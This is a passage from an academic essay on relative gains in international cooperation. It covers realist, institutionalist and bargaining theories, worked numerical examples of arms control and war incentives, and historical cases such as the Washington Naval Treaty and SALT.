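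How far this applies to weapons is debatable. A realist can argue that the United States and the Community were allies with a common enemy, so their k should have been low. If gaps in trade bothered even them, gaps in missiles should bother enemies much more. But the Community can't have feared that American sales to European state companies would lead to an American invasion. Governments also have ordinary commercial reasons to fight for a larger share of a trade deal. The codes are decent evidence that governments resist lopsided deals, but much weaker evidence that they do so out of fear for their survival, the part of the theory that matters most for arms control.

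### What happens without a deal

Lieshout accepts the basic realist picture but thinks Grieco is too pessimistic. His main objection is that Grieco compares a state's gain with its partner's and neglects the status quo, meaning what the state would have without the deal. A state may hate that an ally will gain far more from an alliance, but it will join if the alternative is certain destruction by a third state. Conversely, a state that would gain more than its partner should still refuse if it prefers the status quo.

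Lieshout also shows that Grieco's formula and his verbal rule can give different answers. Suppose an arrangement brings one state 25 and its partner 60. Under the rule, the state refuses because its partner gains 35 more. But if k is 0.7, the formula gives 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, and the state accepts, since Lieshout takes any result above 0 as a reason to cooperate. If the partner gains only one unit more than the state, the state refuses only if k is very large. Grieco introduced k to show how hard cooperation is, but with moderate values of k his formula predicts more cooperation than his rule does.

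In this example the state only narrowly accepts the deal, and it would refuse if k were 0.72. It would also refuse at 0.7 if having no deal were worth 1 to each side, because 0.5 is less than 1. This supports Lieshout's point about the status quo, since 0 is the right cutoff only if the payoffs are measured from what each state already has.

A realist can answer by dropping the rule and keeping the formula. Grieco already expects k to be low among allies with a common enemy, and Mearsheimer expects states to ally against shared threats, so Lieshout's alliance example fits their theory once the status quo is included. Germany and the Soviet Union cooperated against Poland in 1939 without being friends. The formula also gives sensible results for lopsided deals, since a small gap shouldn't stop a state from accepting a large gain.

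The reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test. If k can take any value above 0, a realist can explain every failed negotiation by a high k and every successful one by a low k. To avoid this, researchers have to estimate k before the negotiation, from the alliance between the parties or the military uses of what they are trading. Powell would instead derive the concern about relative gains from the constraints states face. Grieco considered this approach constructive but incomplete in the 1993 exchange *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal).

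Lieshout also argues that differences in capabilities make states less sensitive to gaps in gains, which would make cooperation easier between a strong state and a weak one than between equals. That seems plausible when the stronger state's lead is large enough that it can give some of it up. The weaker state may be less willing to cooperate if the agreement would make its disadvantage permanent.

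### Do institutions only mirror power?

Mearsheimer also argues that institutions have little effect of their own. In his view, the most powerful states write the rules to keep or increase their share of power, so the rules largely reflect the balance of power. He accepts that rivals can cooperate, and cites the superpowers' Cold War arms control agreements as deals that roughly matched the distribution of power and dealt with worries about cheating. Such a treaty may be useful, but realists would attribute the restraint to the underlying balance of power.

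Mearsheimer's main example is NATO. He grants that it helped prevent a third world war, but regards it as an American tool for managing power against the Soviet Union. He said realists expected that, with the Soviet Union gone, NATO would either disappear or rebuild itself around the new distribution of power. NATO had 16 members when he wrote and 32 by 2024. A realist could call that rebuilding, but the prediction is hard to disprove because it covers both outcomes.

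Ruggie (1995), in *The False Premise of Realism*, replies with American policy after 1945. Realists advise a state not to let an ally benefit so much that it could become a serious competitor, but the United States pushed hard for European unification, including a proposed European Defense Community. The diplomat George Kennan, a leading realist, wanted American commitments to Europe to be specific and limited in time, but President Truman chose NATO's broad promise of mutual defense. Ruggie thinks looser commitments might not have lasted as long as the Cold War.

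He admits that the United States would not have supported European unity without the Soviet threat, so a realist can attribute that support to a low k among allies. The slow spread of nuclear weapons is harder for Mearsheimer to explain. Ruggie reports that in 1995 there were fewer than half as many actual and potential nuclear powers as experts and officials had predicted in the late 1950s and early 1960s. Argentina, Brazil and South Africa had recently left the list of problem cases. But forecasts can be wrong for many reasons, and superpower pressure on allies may have limited the spread as much as the nonproliferation institutions did.

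### Why a realist might still want a treaty

Charles Glaser argued in *Realists as Optimists* (1994) that realism's own assumptions often favor cooperation with an enemy. A state that has to look after itself should choose whatever makes it safest, and sometimes that is an arms treaty. Refusing one is also risky, because the state may lose the arms race that follows or frighten its rival into doing something dangerous.

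The earlier calculation for the agreement that gives A 3 and B 5 assumed that the two states would stay level without it. Suppose instead that a race is equally likely to leave A 4 behind or 4 ahead, that A's own payoff is 1 either way, and that A gets nothing extra from being ahead. A's utility is 1 − 4k if it falls behind and 1 if it leads, so the race is worth 1 − 2k on average. The agreement is worth 3 − 2k. A should sign at any value of k, because its fear of falling behind lowers the value of both options by 2k.

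Glaser also thinks that a state should care more about what its forces can do, such as holding off an invasion, than about its share of total power. On this view, if both sides give up missiles suited to a surprise attack, A has little reason to mind that B becomes safer, since a rival that feels safe is less likely to strike first in a crisis. Grieco's formula subtracts B's gain from A's utility, which makes sense if B gains military strength but much less sense if B gains safety from attack.

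Whether states can gain safety this way depends partly on Jervis's two conditions for weapons. A ban on offensive weapons is most useful when attack has the advantage and each side can tell offensive forces from defensive ones. If the two kinds of force look alike, negotiators will struggle to write the ban. If defense has a large advantage, states may be able to make themselves safe without one.

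Glaser's argument is a good answer to realists who treat competition as the cautious choice. It is less persuasive for a state that is confident of winning an arms race, or that thinks its rival could cheat and win before being caught.

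## The bargaining case: what matters is whether an advantage can be turned into force

Economists assume that a firm wants profit whether it is a monopoly or has a hundred competitors, and that it sets different prices in the two cases because its market is different. Miller, in *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*, uses this comparison to explain what went wrong in the argument between realists and institutionalists. The two camps explained states' behavior by making different assumptions about what states want, and no evidence could settle which assumption was right. Bargaining theorists assume that states' goals stay the same and ask how a state's circumstances change what it does, most importantly whether a rival could use its gains to attack.

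### One motive, two kinds of behavior

In *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, Powell assumes that states want only to get as much as they can for themselves and take no pleasure in a rival's loss. They first decide whether to cooperate, which determines how much each gains. Later they can fight, and the state that gained more is more likely to win. Whether either state wants to fight depends on what fighting costs.

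These numbers are invented for illustration and are not Powell's. State A gets 3 from an agreement and state B gets 5. Without it, each gets 1. In peace, each state then has a future worth 10. In war, the winner takes both futures, worth 20 in total, and the loser gets nothing more. States that gained equally have an even chance of winning, and each unit of advantage adds 5 percentage points to the chance of the state that gained more. The agreement puts B ahead by 2, so B would have a 60 percent chance of winning.

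If B attacks, it can expect 60 percent of 20, or 12, minus the cost of the war. Peace gives it 10. B will therefore attack if war costs it less than 2, and A has to consider this before signing.

| Cost of war to each side | B's choice after the agreement | A's total if it signs | A's total if it refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Attack | 3 + 8 − 1 = 10 | 1 + 10 = 11 |
| 3 | Peace | 3 + 10 = 13 | 1 + 10 = 11 |

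A refuses the agreement when war would do it little damage and signs when war would do it great damage, although it wants the same thing in both cases. Fitting Grieco's k to these choices would put A's k above 1 in the first case and no higher than 1 in the second. According to Miller, Powell complained in a 1994 article that scholars had treated concern about relative gains as a cause of states' behavior when it was an effect of their security situation.

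Both older theories then become special cases. If war would be so destructive that no likely advantage would make it worthwhile, states can ignore their rivals' gains and worry only about cheating, as institutionalists expect. If war would do little damage, even a small gap in gains is dangerous, and states behave as realists expect.

The cost of war also affects treaties with equal terms. Suppose A and B agree to hold back for 3 each, but A cheats and gets 5 while B gets 0. A is now 5 ahead and would win a war 75 percent of the time. If war costs 3, A can expect 5 + 15 − 3 = 17 by cheating and attacking, compared with 13 for keeping the treaty. In the repeated game, B could punish A by arming the next year, but here B may not survive that long. Miller argues that the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma if one player can eliminate the other.

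The cost of war is a more concrete quantity for researchers to estimate than k, though both they and the governments involved may get it wrong.

### Terms come before enforcement

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argues that nearly every attempt at cooperation involves two problems. The parties first bargain over which of several acceptable deals to adopt, and then have to enforce the one they choose. He therefore criticizes the habit of treating an issue as either a prisoner's dilemma or a problem of choosing among deals.

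Bargaining can be hard even if every possible deal is better than none. In 1993, India and China reaffirmed their existing border arrangements, which China had largely imposed after 1962. Miller counts this as a relative loss for India, regardless of any goodwill that followed, because only one country can hold the land.

In Fearon's model, two sides, A and B, can agree on one of two deals. A prefers one and B the other, but both would take either over no deal. Each holds out, losing the benefits of an agreement in the meantime, until one gives in. They then play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the chosen deal sets the payoffs for cooperation.

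Institutionalists are right that a long shadow of the future makes an agreement easier to enforce, but it also makes the terms harder to settle. Better terms are worth more to a state that will enjoy them for decades, and a patient state loses little by waiting another year for them. Fearon therefore finds that patient states may hold out longer.

The mathematics is fairly simple. Let A's preferred deal be worth x to A and the other deal y, while B gets 1 − x or 1 − y. Going without a deal costs the two states c₁ and c₂ a year, and both discount the future at a yearly rate r, which is low when δ is high. Each state is willing to keep waiting only if the chance that its rival will give in makes up for the cost of the wait. When the prize is larger and waiting is cheaper, a smaller chance is enough, so standoffs last longer. If the states don't settle at once, the average delay is

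(x − y) / (r[1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])

In Fearon's example, x is 1, y is 0 and both costs are 5, so a state's preferred deal is worth 20 percent more than the other one, measured against no agreement. At a discount rate of 10 percent (a δ of about 0.9), the average delay is one year. The same formula gives two years for a δ of about 0.95 and five years for 0.98.

These are the slowest outcomes the model allows. In others, one side may concede immediately. The restriction to two deals also matters, because standard bargaining models predict immediate agreement when states can settle on something in between and know each other's position. Fearon argues that long standoffs can still occur when each side is unsure how badly the other needs a deal, because a state can hold out to show that it can do without one. But he acknowledges that bargaining theory gives no clear general answer.

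Fearon's evidence is suggestive. Governments often settle short-term matters quickly, such as joint intervention in currency markets, while Russia and Japan have let the dispute over the Kuril Islands damage their relations for decades. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, negotiators made the key concessions in 1967, just before the American government's authority from Congress expired. These comparisons can't separate the effect of patience from the effects of other differences between territorial disputes and currency policy, and Fearon does not present them as a full test.

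The model also explains why studies of negotiations may understate how much the fear of cheating limits cooperation. If states expect that nobody could enforce a deal, they have little reason to bargain seriously over its terms. They may not negotiate at all, or may sign something vague for political reasons. Serious negotiations therefore tend to occur where enforcement looks manageable. Scholars who study them find a lot of haggling and little fear of cheating, but that fear may have prevented many other negotiations from starting.

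Fearon uses the same distinction to narrow the relative-gains problem. A gap in gains blocks a deal only if the state that gets ahead can't credibly promise not to exploit its lead, and the two can't divide the gains so as to preserve the balance between them. In the example where war does little damage, a side payment of 1 from B would leave neither state with a reason to attack. Fearon complains that realists have not explained why states would fail to make such adjustments. The reason could be stubborn bargaining or great uncertainty about who will benefit. He also reads much of Grieco's trade evidence as ordinary bargaining.

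### Holding out in the early Cold War

The American–Soviet arms race is hard to explain with the simple repeated game. Both governments spent the 1950s building weapons, even though they expected to face each other for a long time, which should have given them good reason to restrain themselves.

Part of the explanation is that neither side could check what the other was doing. The Soviets refused inspections because they expected the inspectors to spy. When the American diplomat Averell Harriman denied this, Khrushchev compared the inspectors to a mouse in a room with a piece of cheese. Coe and Vaynman later built a model around this fear. Serious bargaining began in the early 1960s, on an issue that did not require inspectors. Talks on banning all nuclear tests had dragged on for six years, largely because of disputes over inspections, but each side could detect the other's atmospheric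 tests from outside, and the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 covered those. Satellites then made it possible to negotiate SALT I, the 1972 agreements on missiles and missile defenses, and the main arguments moved to which missiles would count and how many each side could have.

Fearon nevertheless doubts that monitoring was the main obstacle in the 1950s. John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, supported the "Open Skies" proposal of 1955, but mainly to relieve public and allied pressure for arms control. In a memo that June, he argued that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that America's greater potential gave it bargaining power that "should not be cheaply relinquished".

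The political scientist Matthew Evangelista had interpreted this period as a game of Deadlock, in which most American officials preferred the arms race to any agreement they could imagine getting. Fearon thinks Dulles and President Eisenhower disliked the cost of the race but expected the Soviets to give in first. Both interpretations explain why the United States turned down the deals on offer, but they differ over whether it would have accepted a better one.

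The memo supports Fearon's view of Dulles, who would have had little reason to save bargaining power for a bargain he didn't want. It is weaker evidence about the rest of the government. Evangelista argued that the Joint Chiefs of Staff did not regard the race as costly and could block concessions. Fearon replies that they had no formal veto, though he admits that their testimony to Congress could sometimes amount to one. If the plan was to wait for better terms, the wait from the memo to SALT I lasted seventeen years.

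### The war constraint

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a state can build weapons forever but can never use them. In Fearon's 2018 model, two states choose in each period how much to arm and whether to attack. Arms help them deter an attack, take territory and get their way in disputes that stop short of war.

That last use gives each state a reason to build more than it needs for deterrence. If both do so, their extra arms cancel out and both waste money. An agreement can save some of that money, but if arms fall below a certain level, a state could gain by arming quickly and attacking before its rival responded. Fearon calls this lower limit the *war constraint*. Negotiators can't set it the way they set a treaty's ceiling, because it depends on what each state would gain by attacking.

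An invented example shows why moderate cuts can be safer than deep ones. States A and B each have 1,000 tanks. An attack succeeds if the attacker has at least 1.5 times as many tanks as the defender, and either state could secretly build 200 more before the other responded.

| Agreed limit for each state | Cheater's force after breakout | Advantage | Would an attack succeed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,200 | 1.2 to 1 | No |
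| 500 | 700 | 1.4 to 1 | No |
| 300 | 500 | 1.7 to 1 | Yes |
| 100 | 300 | 3 to 1 | Yes |

If H is the number of tanks a state could hide and R is the ratio it needs for victory, the agreed limit L is safe only if L + H is less than R × L. That means

L > H/(R − 1)

Here the limit has to be above 400 tanks. If better monitoring reduced the possible secret build-up to 100, any limit above 200 would be safe. Inspections can therefore allow deeper cuts, as well as making existing ones easier to enforce.

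The example leaves out how much a state wants its rival's territory and how much harm a war would do. A state that wants no territory might be safe with far fewer tanks. The ratio also fits nuclear weapons poorly, because a state with a few warheads that can survive an attack can do terrible damage to one with many more. But the problem returns at very low numbers. If both states promised to have no warheads, a small hidden stock would matter enormously.

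Fearon (2011), in *Arming and Arms Races*, an earlier draft, models what happens when weapons accumulate and there is no treaty. In the simplest version, each state can add one unit of arms per period, and an attacker needs a certain ratio of forces to win. If attack is tempting enough and the states are patient, both build until one more unit would not be enough for a successful attack. If an attacker needs twice the defender's force, they stop at two units each, since three against two is not enough. If it needs three times the defender's force, they stop at one each. The race lasts longer as the required ratio falls toward one to one. Poor monitoring also prolongs it, because a state can get further ahead before its rival reacts.

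An arms race that levels off is therefore weak evidence that a treaty or an understanding ended it, because the rivals may have reached the point where more weapons would not help either of them attack. In a fuller version of the model, they may also fight at the start, because the build-up needed for a stable peace would cost too much.

The cost of deterrence can also make peace less stable. Suppose A earns 10 a year and spends 2 on arms, leaving 8. If deterring B comes to require spending 4, A has only 6 left. But if A defeated B and had no other rival, it would need no army and could keep all 10, plus whatever it took from B. The extra spending makes peace less valuable to A without making victory less valuable, so B needs more arms to deter A. Buying those arms makes peace less valuable to B in turn, so A needs more arms to deter B. Fearon distinguishes this feedback from the usual security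 dilemma because the states in his model can know exactly what their rivals want and still spend heavily on arms to keep the peace.

### When attack gets easier

A treaty can become unsafe even if both sides comply with it fully. In the tank example, an attacker needed an advantage of 1.5 to 1. If a new technology reduced this to 1.2 to 1, the lowest safe limit would rise from just over 400 tanks to just over 1,000, and the two states could no longer cut their forces at all.

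In *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, Bressler, Trager and Dafoe extend Fearon's 2018 model to ask how the offense-defense balance affects states' overall welfare. They find a U shape, in which welfare falls as attack gains the advantage, then rises again past a certain point. This only partly supports the argument, made by Jervis and many others, that states are worse off when attack has the advantage.

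When defense has a large advantage, small armies are enough to keep the peace. As attacking becomes easier, states have to spend more on deterrence, which keeps the peace but leaves them poorer. Past some point, deterrence fails and they fight. If attacking becomes easier still, war becomes less destructive because it is more likely to end quickly. States also spend less on their armies, since attacking first matters more than having a slightly larger force. The worst outcomes are between these extremes, where deterrence is expensive and wars are long.

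Some of the improvement comes after the war, when the winner has no rival left and can stop paying for arms. Bressler and colleagues point to Japan, whose warlords fought for more than a century before three leaders unified the country with new weapons and better organization. In China, the state of Qin ended the Warring States period by conquering its rivals in nine years.

This result is surprising, but it is a poor reason to welcome offensive weapons. Each state's welfare in the model is an average over winning and being eliminated, and few governments would accept a coin toss between the two for the sake of a good average. Bressler and colleagues also urge caution. Leaders have often overestimated the advantage of attacking, as Austria-Hungary did in Serbia in 1914 and Iraq did in Iran in 1980, and the quick wars they expected lasted for years. States would do best with a strong defensive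 advantage, and if they are going to unite, they can avoid war by forming a voluntary federation.

### Promises that do not survive a shift in power

War destroys things the two sides could have divided, so there should usually be a settlement that both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), Fearon asked why even rational leaders sometimes fail to reach one. One reason is that they have incentives to bluff about their strength and resolve. Another is a *commitment problem*, in which a deal fails because one party would have reason to break it later and cannot credibly promise not to.

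Another invented example shows how this can happen when power is shifting. A and B have 10 a year to divide for ten years, and neither discounts the future. Each side would lose 10 by fighting a war, and the winner would take everything from then on. A would have a 70 percent chance of winning if it fought now, but a 30 percent chance from next year.

If A fights now, it can expect 70 − 10 = 60. Suppose A waits and B lets it have all 10 this year. From next year, B could fight and expect 70 percent of the remaining 90, minus 10 for the war, or 53. B will accept no less than that, so A can get at most 37 in the later years and 47 altogether. That is less than 60, so A attacks now.

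Both would be better off if A received 6.5 every year and B received 3.5. A would get 65 in total instead of the 60 it could expect from war now, and B would get 35 instead of 20. B would gladly promise this today, and neither side is bluffing or mistaken about anyone's strength. But next year B could get 53 by fighting, compared with 31.5 by keeping its promise, and A knows this.

Whether A starts a war depends on the size of the shift. If B's chance of winning rose only to 50 percent, B could demand no more than 35 of the remaining 90. A could then get up to 65 without a war and would have no reason to start one. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Powell argued that large, rapid shifts in power lie behind several kinds of conflict that scholars had explained separately. In a territorial dispute, for example, a state may refuse to give up a strategic hill it could otherwise do without,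 because the new owner could use it to demand more.

Arms control can help here if it limits the growth in B's power. B can't credibly promise to limit its demands once it is strong, but it may be able to stop the weapons program that would make it strong, provided A can check that it has. A badly designed treaty can also create the problem. If A has to dismantle its forces this year and B only next year, B may have a strong reason to ask for new terms in the months between.

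Leventoğlu and Slantchev argue in *The Armed Peace* that this account of war is incomplete because it does not explain how fighting solves the commitment problem. They model war as a series of battles with chances to settle along the way. In the model, both sides want to settle as soon as possible, so neither can credibly threaten a long war in response to a surprise attack. An attacker therefore expects to lose less, which makes a surprise attack more tempting and can make peace harder to keep.

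### Common ground and a missing layer

Bargaining theorists accept much of the institutionalist case. When force is not a realistic option, repeated dealings can sustain cooperation much as Keohane and Axelrod described. When force is an option, better monitoring allows deeper arms cuts. Fearon adds that regimes deserve more attention as places to bargain. Past settlements can supply focal points, and a government may give way to avoid blame for wrecking the regime. But the longer states expect a regime to last, the harder they may bargain over its rules at the start.

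Bargaining theorists also accept the realists' point that an honest partner can become dangerous by growing stronger. Tit for tat is little use against a state that has gained enough to make retaliation ineffective. But they don't think anarchy makes every unequal gain a threat. The danger varies with the cost of war, the advantage of attacking and the speed at which power is shifting.

Critics often object that models of this kind treat each state as a single actor with one set of interests. Bressler and colleagues make this assumption openly, and Fearon concedes that real states don't fit it. Agencies and interest groups at home may prevent a leader from making a sensible compromise. Elections can make a government impatient even if the country will face the same rival for another fifty years. Domestic politics sometimes helps, as in the Kennedy Round, where Congress supplied the deadline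 that the negotiators had failed to set.

The objection is most serious for the losses expected from war, on which so much of the theory depends. Leaders who expect to keep their jobs and their lives may think they have little to lose from a war, even if it would ruin their country. Their rivals then need to know what those leaders would personally lose, which is much harder to estimate than the number of tanks.

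## When do unequal gains block an agreement?

Institutionalists, realists and bargaining theorists accept that a state may turn down an agreement that would benefit it because its rival would benefit more. They disagree about how often this happens and whether negotiators can prevent it by changing the terms. The answer depends partly on how many rivals a state has to worry about.

### Two rivals or ten

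Suppose A and B make a deal that brings each of them 2, and each values only its own gain minus the average gain of all other states. If no other states exist, the deal is worth 2 − 2 = 0 to A. If there is a third state, C, which gains nothing, the average gain of the others is 1 and the deal is worth 1 to A. With ten states in total, eight of which gain nothing, it is worth about 1.8. The value rises because A and B both gain relative to the states outside the deal, even though neither gains relative to the other.

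This simplifies Snidal's 1991 argument. In his model, states can also value absolute gains. He also finds that concern for relative gains harms cooperation much less if the situation was not a prisoner's dilemma to begin with.

Adding states can even make a lopsided deal acceptable. Suppose state A gains 2 from a deal and state B gains 4, while every state gets 0 without it. A follows Grieco's formula with k = 1.5 and compares its gain with the average gain of the other states.

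| States in the system | Average gain of the others | Value of the deal to A |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | −1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 4.3 |

A refuses the deal if B is the only other state, but wants it once there is a third. This assumes that A compares its gain with the average gain of the other states, which treats them all as equally dangerous. If A gives B 90 percent of the weight in its comparison and C only 10 percent, the deal is worth −0.4 with three states, and A refuses again. A's decision therefore depends on how many serious rivals it has. The world had well over a hundred states by the 1970s, but American officials negotiating over missiles mostly compared their arsenal with the Soviet Union's.

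Another objection comes from an EU-funded research project listed in the CORDIS database. In Snidal's model, two states cooperate while the rest stay outside. The project's author argues that the model's conclusion is wrong for public goods, which benefit states whether or not they helped to provide them. If ten states all gain 2 from cleaner air, each gains the same as the average of the others and so values the agreement at 0, just as it would if there were only two states.

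Outside states can make an arms treaty between A and B less attractive. If A and B each scrap a hundred warships, C becomes stronger relative to both without giving up anything. Outsiders make a trade deal between A and B more attractive, because the deal puts A and B further ahead of them.

Grieco, Powell and Snidal argued over these models in 1993. Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist argument. Snidal answered with a further proof that relative gains matter less as the number of states grows, even without those assumptions. Grieco's objection to Powell was that the cost of war is only one of several things that make states sensitive to a partner's gains. Powell replied by discussing what researchers learn from different assumptions about states' preferences and the constraints they face. Both he and Snidal said their work drew on realism and institutionalism.

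Snidal's proof is a good answer to the complaint about his assumptions, but no proof can show how many rivals a government worries about, or how much it worries about them. Researchers need evidence about people and governments to find that out.

### What experiments show

In *Motivations for Choice*, Rousseau (2002) used a survey and a repeated game to test whether people care about relative gains. How much participants cared varied with their own beliefs, the opponent and the situation. Many followed a different rule, such as aiming for equal shares. Some cared about relative gains when they stood to gain but about absolute gains when they stood to lose.

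Rousseau also asked students at four American universities, and separately Virginia residents, about a trade agreement that would give the United States small gains and another country major gains. He chose the other country at random from Russia, China, Japan and Canada. People were more willing to support the agreement if the partner was Russia or Canada than if it was China or Japan. Fear of attack can't fully explain this, because Japan was an ally and Russia had thousands of nuclear weapons. Respondents may have been thinking about economic competition.

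Another experiment, by the political scientists Richard Herrmann, Philip Tetlock and Matthew Diascro, used twelve trade scenarios that varied who gained more and whether the partner was rich or poor, an ally or an enemy. Americans were most in favor of restricting trade when a rich enemy would gain more than the United States, which is closer to what realists expect.

In August 2018, during the American–Chinese trade war, researchers surveyed 1,733 Americans and told some of them that removing limits on imports would benefit both countries. Support fell by 0.71 points on a seven-point scale when they added that China would gain significantly more. When the partner was an unnamed country, support fell by only 0.29 points, which could plausibly be due to chance.

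Other participants considered new import limits that would help Americans and hurt the Chinese. Support fell by 0.57 when participants learned that Chinese losses would be significantly larger than American gains, and many explained that they did not want to harm people abroad. A person who cared only about relative gains should instead like such limits more if they hurt China more.

People also seem to mind falling behind more than they enjoy being ahead. In *Fair Share?*, Brutger and Rathbun (2021) described trade agreements in which the United States and another country each cut tariffs by 30, 60 or 90 percent, and found that Americans judged fairness asymmetrically. A later analysis of the data showed this pattern clearly among white respondents, who made up most of the sample. On a scale from −2 to 2, they supported deals that favored the United States 0.65 points more than deals that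 favored the other country, but only 0.09 points more than equal deals. They resemble Grieco's defensive states in this respect. Black respondents rated lopsided deals as equally unfair whichever country they favored.

All these experiments concern trade. Gottfried and Trager's *A Preference for War* comes closer to arms control. It reports a survey experiment on how Americans judge a president who compromises or goes to war over a disputed good. In some conflicts, approval depended on whether the division was fair, so a president seeking approval would want a fair share and would take risks rather than accept less. Aggressive words from the foreign leader made war more popular and compromise less popular. Such words don't change the military balance, but they may change what people think the other side intends.

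These surveys can't give a direct estimate of k, because the respondents were not responsible for anyone's defense, and a voter who wants an equal share out of fairness gives the same answer as one who fears the partner. The results suggest that k is not a fixed feature of anarchy, since answers changed with the partner and with how the researchers described the deal.

### Compensation and its timing

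Andreatta and Koenig-Archibugi (2010) argue in *Which Synthesis?* that unequal gains block an agreement only if the side that gains less cares enough about the gap to give up its own benefits, the parties can't divide the gains more evenly, the side that gains more can't pay the other the difference, and no deal on another issue could restore the balance.

They also claim, more controversially, that relative gains are then just another form of the cheating problem. Suppose B gets its share today and promises to compensate A next year. If A doesn't trust B to keep its promise, the deal fails. An observer would think A refused because B gains more, but A would have signed if it had believed B. A needs much less trust if the two sides exchange everything on the same day.

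Andreatta and Koenig-Archibugi test this on Austria and Prussia in the late eighteenth century, two bitter rivals that watched each other's gains closely. In 1772 they joined Russia in taking territory from Poland. The Austrian chancellor, Prince Kaunitz, insisted on "perfect equality" of gains, and most of the negotiation was about what each piece of land was worth. Each power played down the value of its own share and complained about the others'. Austria received the most land and people, while Prussia's share had great strategic value. The three powers could adjust the borders until the gains were roughly balanced, and they agreed to occupy their shares on the same date.

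The same two states failed to divide lands in Germany. Austria wanted Bavaria, and Prussia wanted Ansbach and Bayreuth. Both preferred to wait until the local rulers died without direct heirs, so that they could claim the territories with some appearance of legality. But nobody knew which ruler would die first, and whichever power got its territory first might refuse to help the other. When the Bavarian ruler died in 1777, Austria made a deal with his successor for a third of the country and sent in troops. It then offered to recognize Prussia's claims to Ansbach and Bayreuth. Frederick the Great suspected that Austria had secretly arranged to take the rest of Bavaria, and refused.

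The comparison is clever because the rivals stayed the same while the timing of the exchange changed. But Russia took part in the Polish deal, and the German lands were under an imperial constitution that neither power wanted to defy openly. The German talks might therefore have failed even with a simultaneous exchange.

Ukraine's agreement to give up the nuclear weapons it inherited from the Soviet Union shows the difference within a single bargain. Russia supplied fuel for Ukraine's power stations as Ukraine gave up the warheads in batches, and both sides did what they had agreed to do. Russia also promised in 1994 to respect Ukraine's borders. It broke that promise in 2014, eighteen years after the last warheads had left Ukraine.

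Compensation has another limit in arms control, because a treaty may forbid the weapons a state would need to offset its rival's larger gains. The political scientist James Morrow pointed out in 1997 that a state whose trading partner is gaining more can spend some of its own gains on extra weapons, so relative gains should rarely stop rivals from trading in peacetime.

### Ten ships to six

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is an example of how negotiators can balance an unequal deal. It allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of capital ships each and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 10 to 6. Japan's navy had wanted 10 to 7. Its planners believed that a fleet attacking across the Pacific would need to be about 1.5 times as strong as the defending fleet. At 10 to 7, the American fleet would have been below that threshold, at 1.43 times the strength of Japan's, but at 10 to 6 it was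 above it, at 1.67 times.

In exchange for the lower figure, the United States agreed not to further fortify its bases in the western Pacific. An American fleet approaching Japan would have had more ships but no well-defended base nearby. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, describes this as each side gaining a different advantage, the Americans in tonnage and the Japanese in Northeast Asia. Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, Japan's chief delegate, also had reason to accept because the United States had far more industry and he expected Japan to do worse in a race than under the treaty, which is Lieshout's point about the status quo.

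The bargain lasted until the end of 1936. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, gave Japan better ratios for smaller ships and equality in submarines. Many Japanese naval officers were furious that it didn't give them more, and opponents of the treaties took control of the navy. In 1934 Japan demanded equal limits overall. Britain and the United States refused, and that December Japan gave notice that it would leave.

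Resentment at holding a lower rank than two Western powers was part of the reason, but Japan's aims had also changed. It had seized Manchuria in 1931 and wanted freedom to expand in China, which the United States might oppose. Unfortified American bases had been good compensation when Japan was worried about defending its home islands, but they were worth less once it wanted to dominate the region. Equal limits would also have favored Japan in practice, because the Americans had to divide their fleet between two oceans.

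### Missiles, bombers and missile defenses

The superpowers faced a harder problem, since their arsenals contained different mixtures of weapons. SALT I's five-year agreement on offensive missiles allowed the United States 1,710 launchers on land and at sea, and the Soviet Union 2,358. It left out bombers, of which the United States had about three times as many, and did not limit the number of warheads each missile could carry, where the United States also led. The higher Soviet ceiling therefore offset American advantages in bombers and warheads.

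Many people in Washington looked only at the two ceilings. Senator Henry Jackson persuaded Congress to ask that any future treaty not leave the United States with lower limits than the Soviet Union. SALT II, signed in 1979, limited each side to 2,400 missile launchers and bombers at first, and later to 2,250. The totals were equal, but the negotiators still traded one kind of weapon for another. The Soviets kept 308 very large missiles that the Americans were not allowed to match, and they dropped their demand to count American aircraft based in Europe. The Senate never voted on the treaty, because the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan ended any realistic chance of approval.

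The concern for fairness found in the surveys explains the demand for equal totals more easily than fear of military weakness does. Equal totals are simple to defend to voters, even when the forces they cover are very different. They also make bargaining less flexible, since negotiators can no longer offer a higher ceiling on one weapon to make up for a lower one on another.

Equal numbers can also hide a state's attempt to gain an advantage. Maurer distinguishes three purposes of arms control: disarmament, stability and advantage. The United States sought both stability and advantage in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, the part of SALT I that limited missile defenses. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, wrote in 1969 that an agreement could preserve "'equality' at worst and a U.S. edge at best".

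Defense Secretary Melvin Laird and his deputy, David Packard, believed that American electronics would eventually produce a far better missile defense than the Soviets could build. They wanted twelve sites, but the Senate needed a tie-breaking vote to approve money for the first phase. Laird and Packard then favored a strict treaty, which would hold the Soviets to the one or two sites that Congress was likely to pay for. The Soviets accepted low limits in principle in 1970. When Congress seemed more willing to fund sites, the Pentagon pushed for four American sites to one Soviet site. American negotiators later reduced this demand to two to one, but the Soviets insisted on equality. The final treaty allowed each side two sites, which they later reduced to one each.

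Even then, Laird and Packard expected the treaty to favor the United States in the long run, because it allowed research on better defenses and let either party withdraw if its supreme interests were at stake. Their opponents at the State Department supported the same text because they thought missile defenses were dangerous and wanted lasting limits. Maurer has less evidence about Soviet motives, as he acknowledges, but his account of the American side is detailed and convincing.

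Uncertainty about relative gains also complicates the realist argument, because it can help rivals reach an agreement. If each rival thinks technology will favor its own side, both can expect to come out ahead on the same measure, even though at most one will. The agreement may be at risk once one of them finds out it was wrong.

### Evidence that would settle the question

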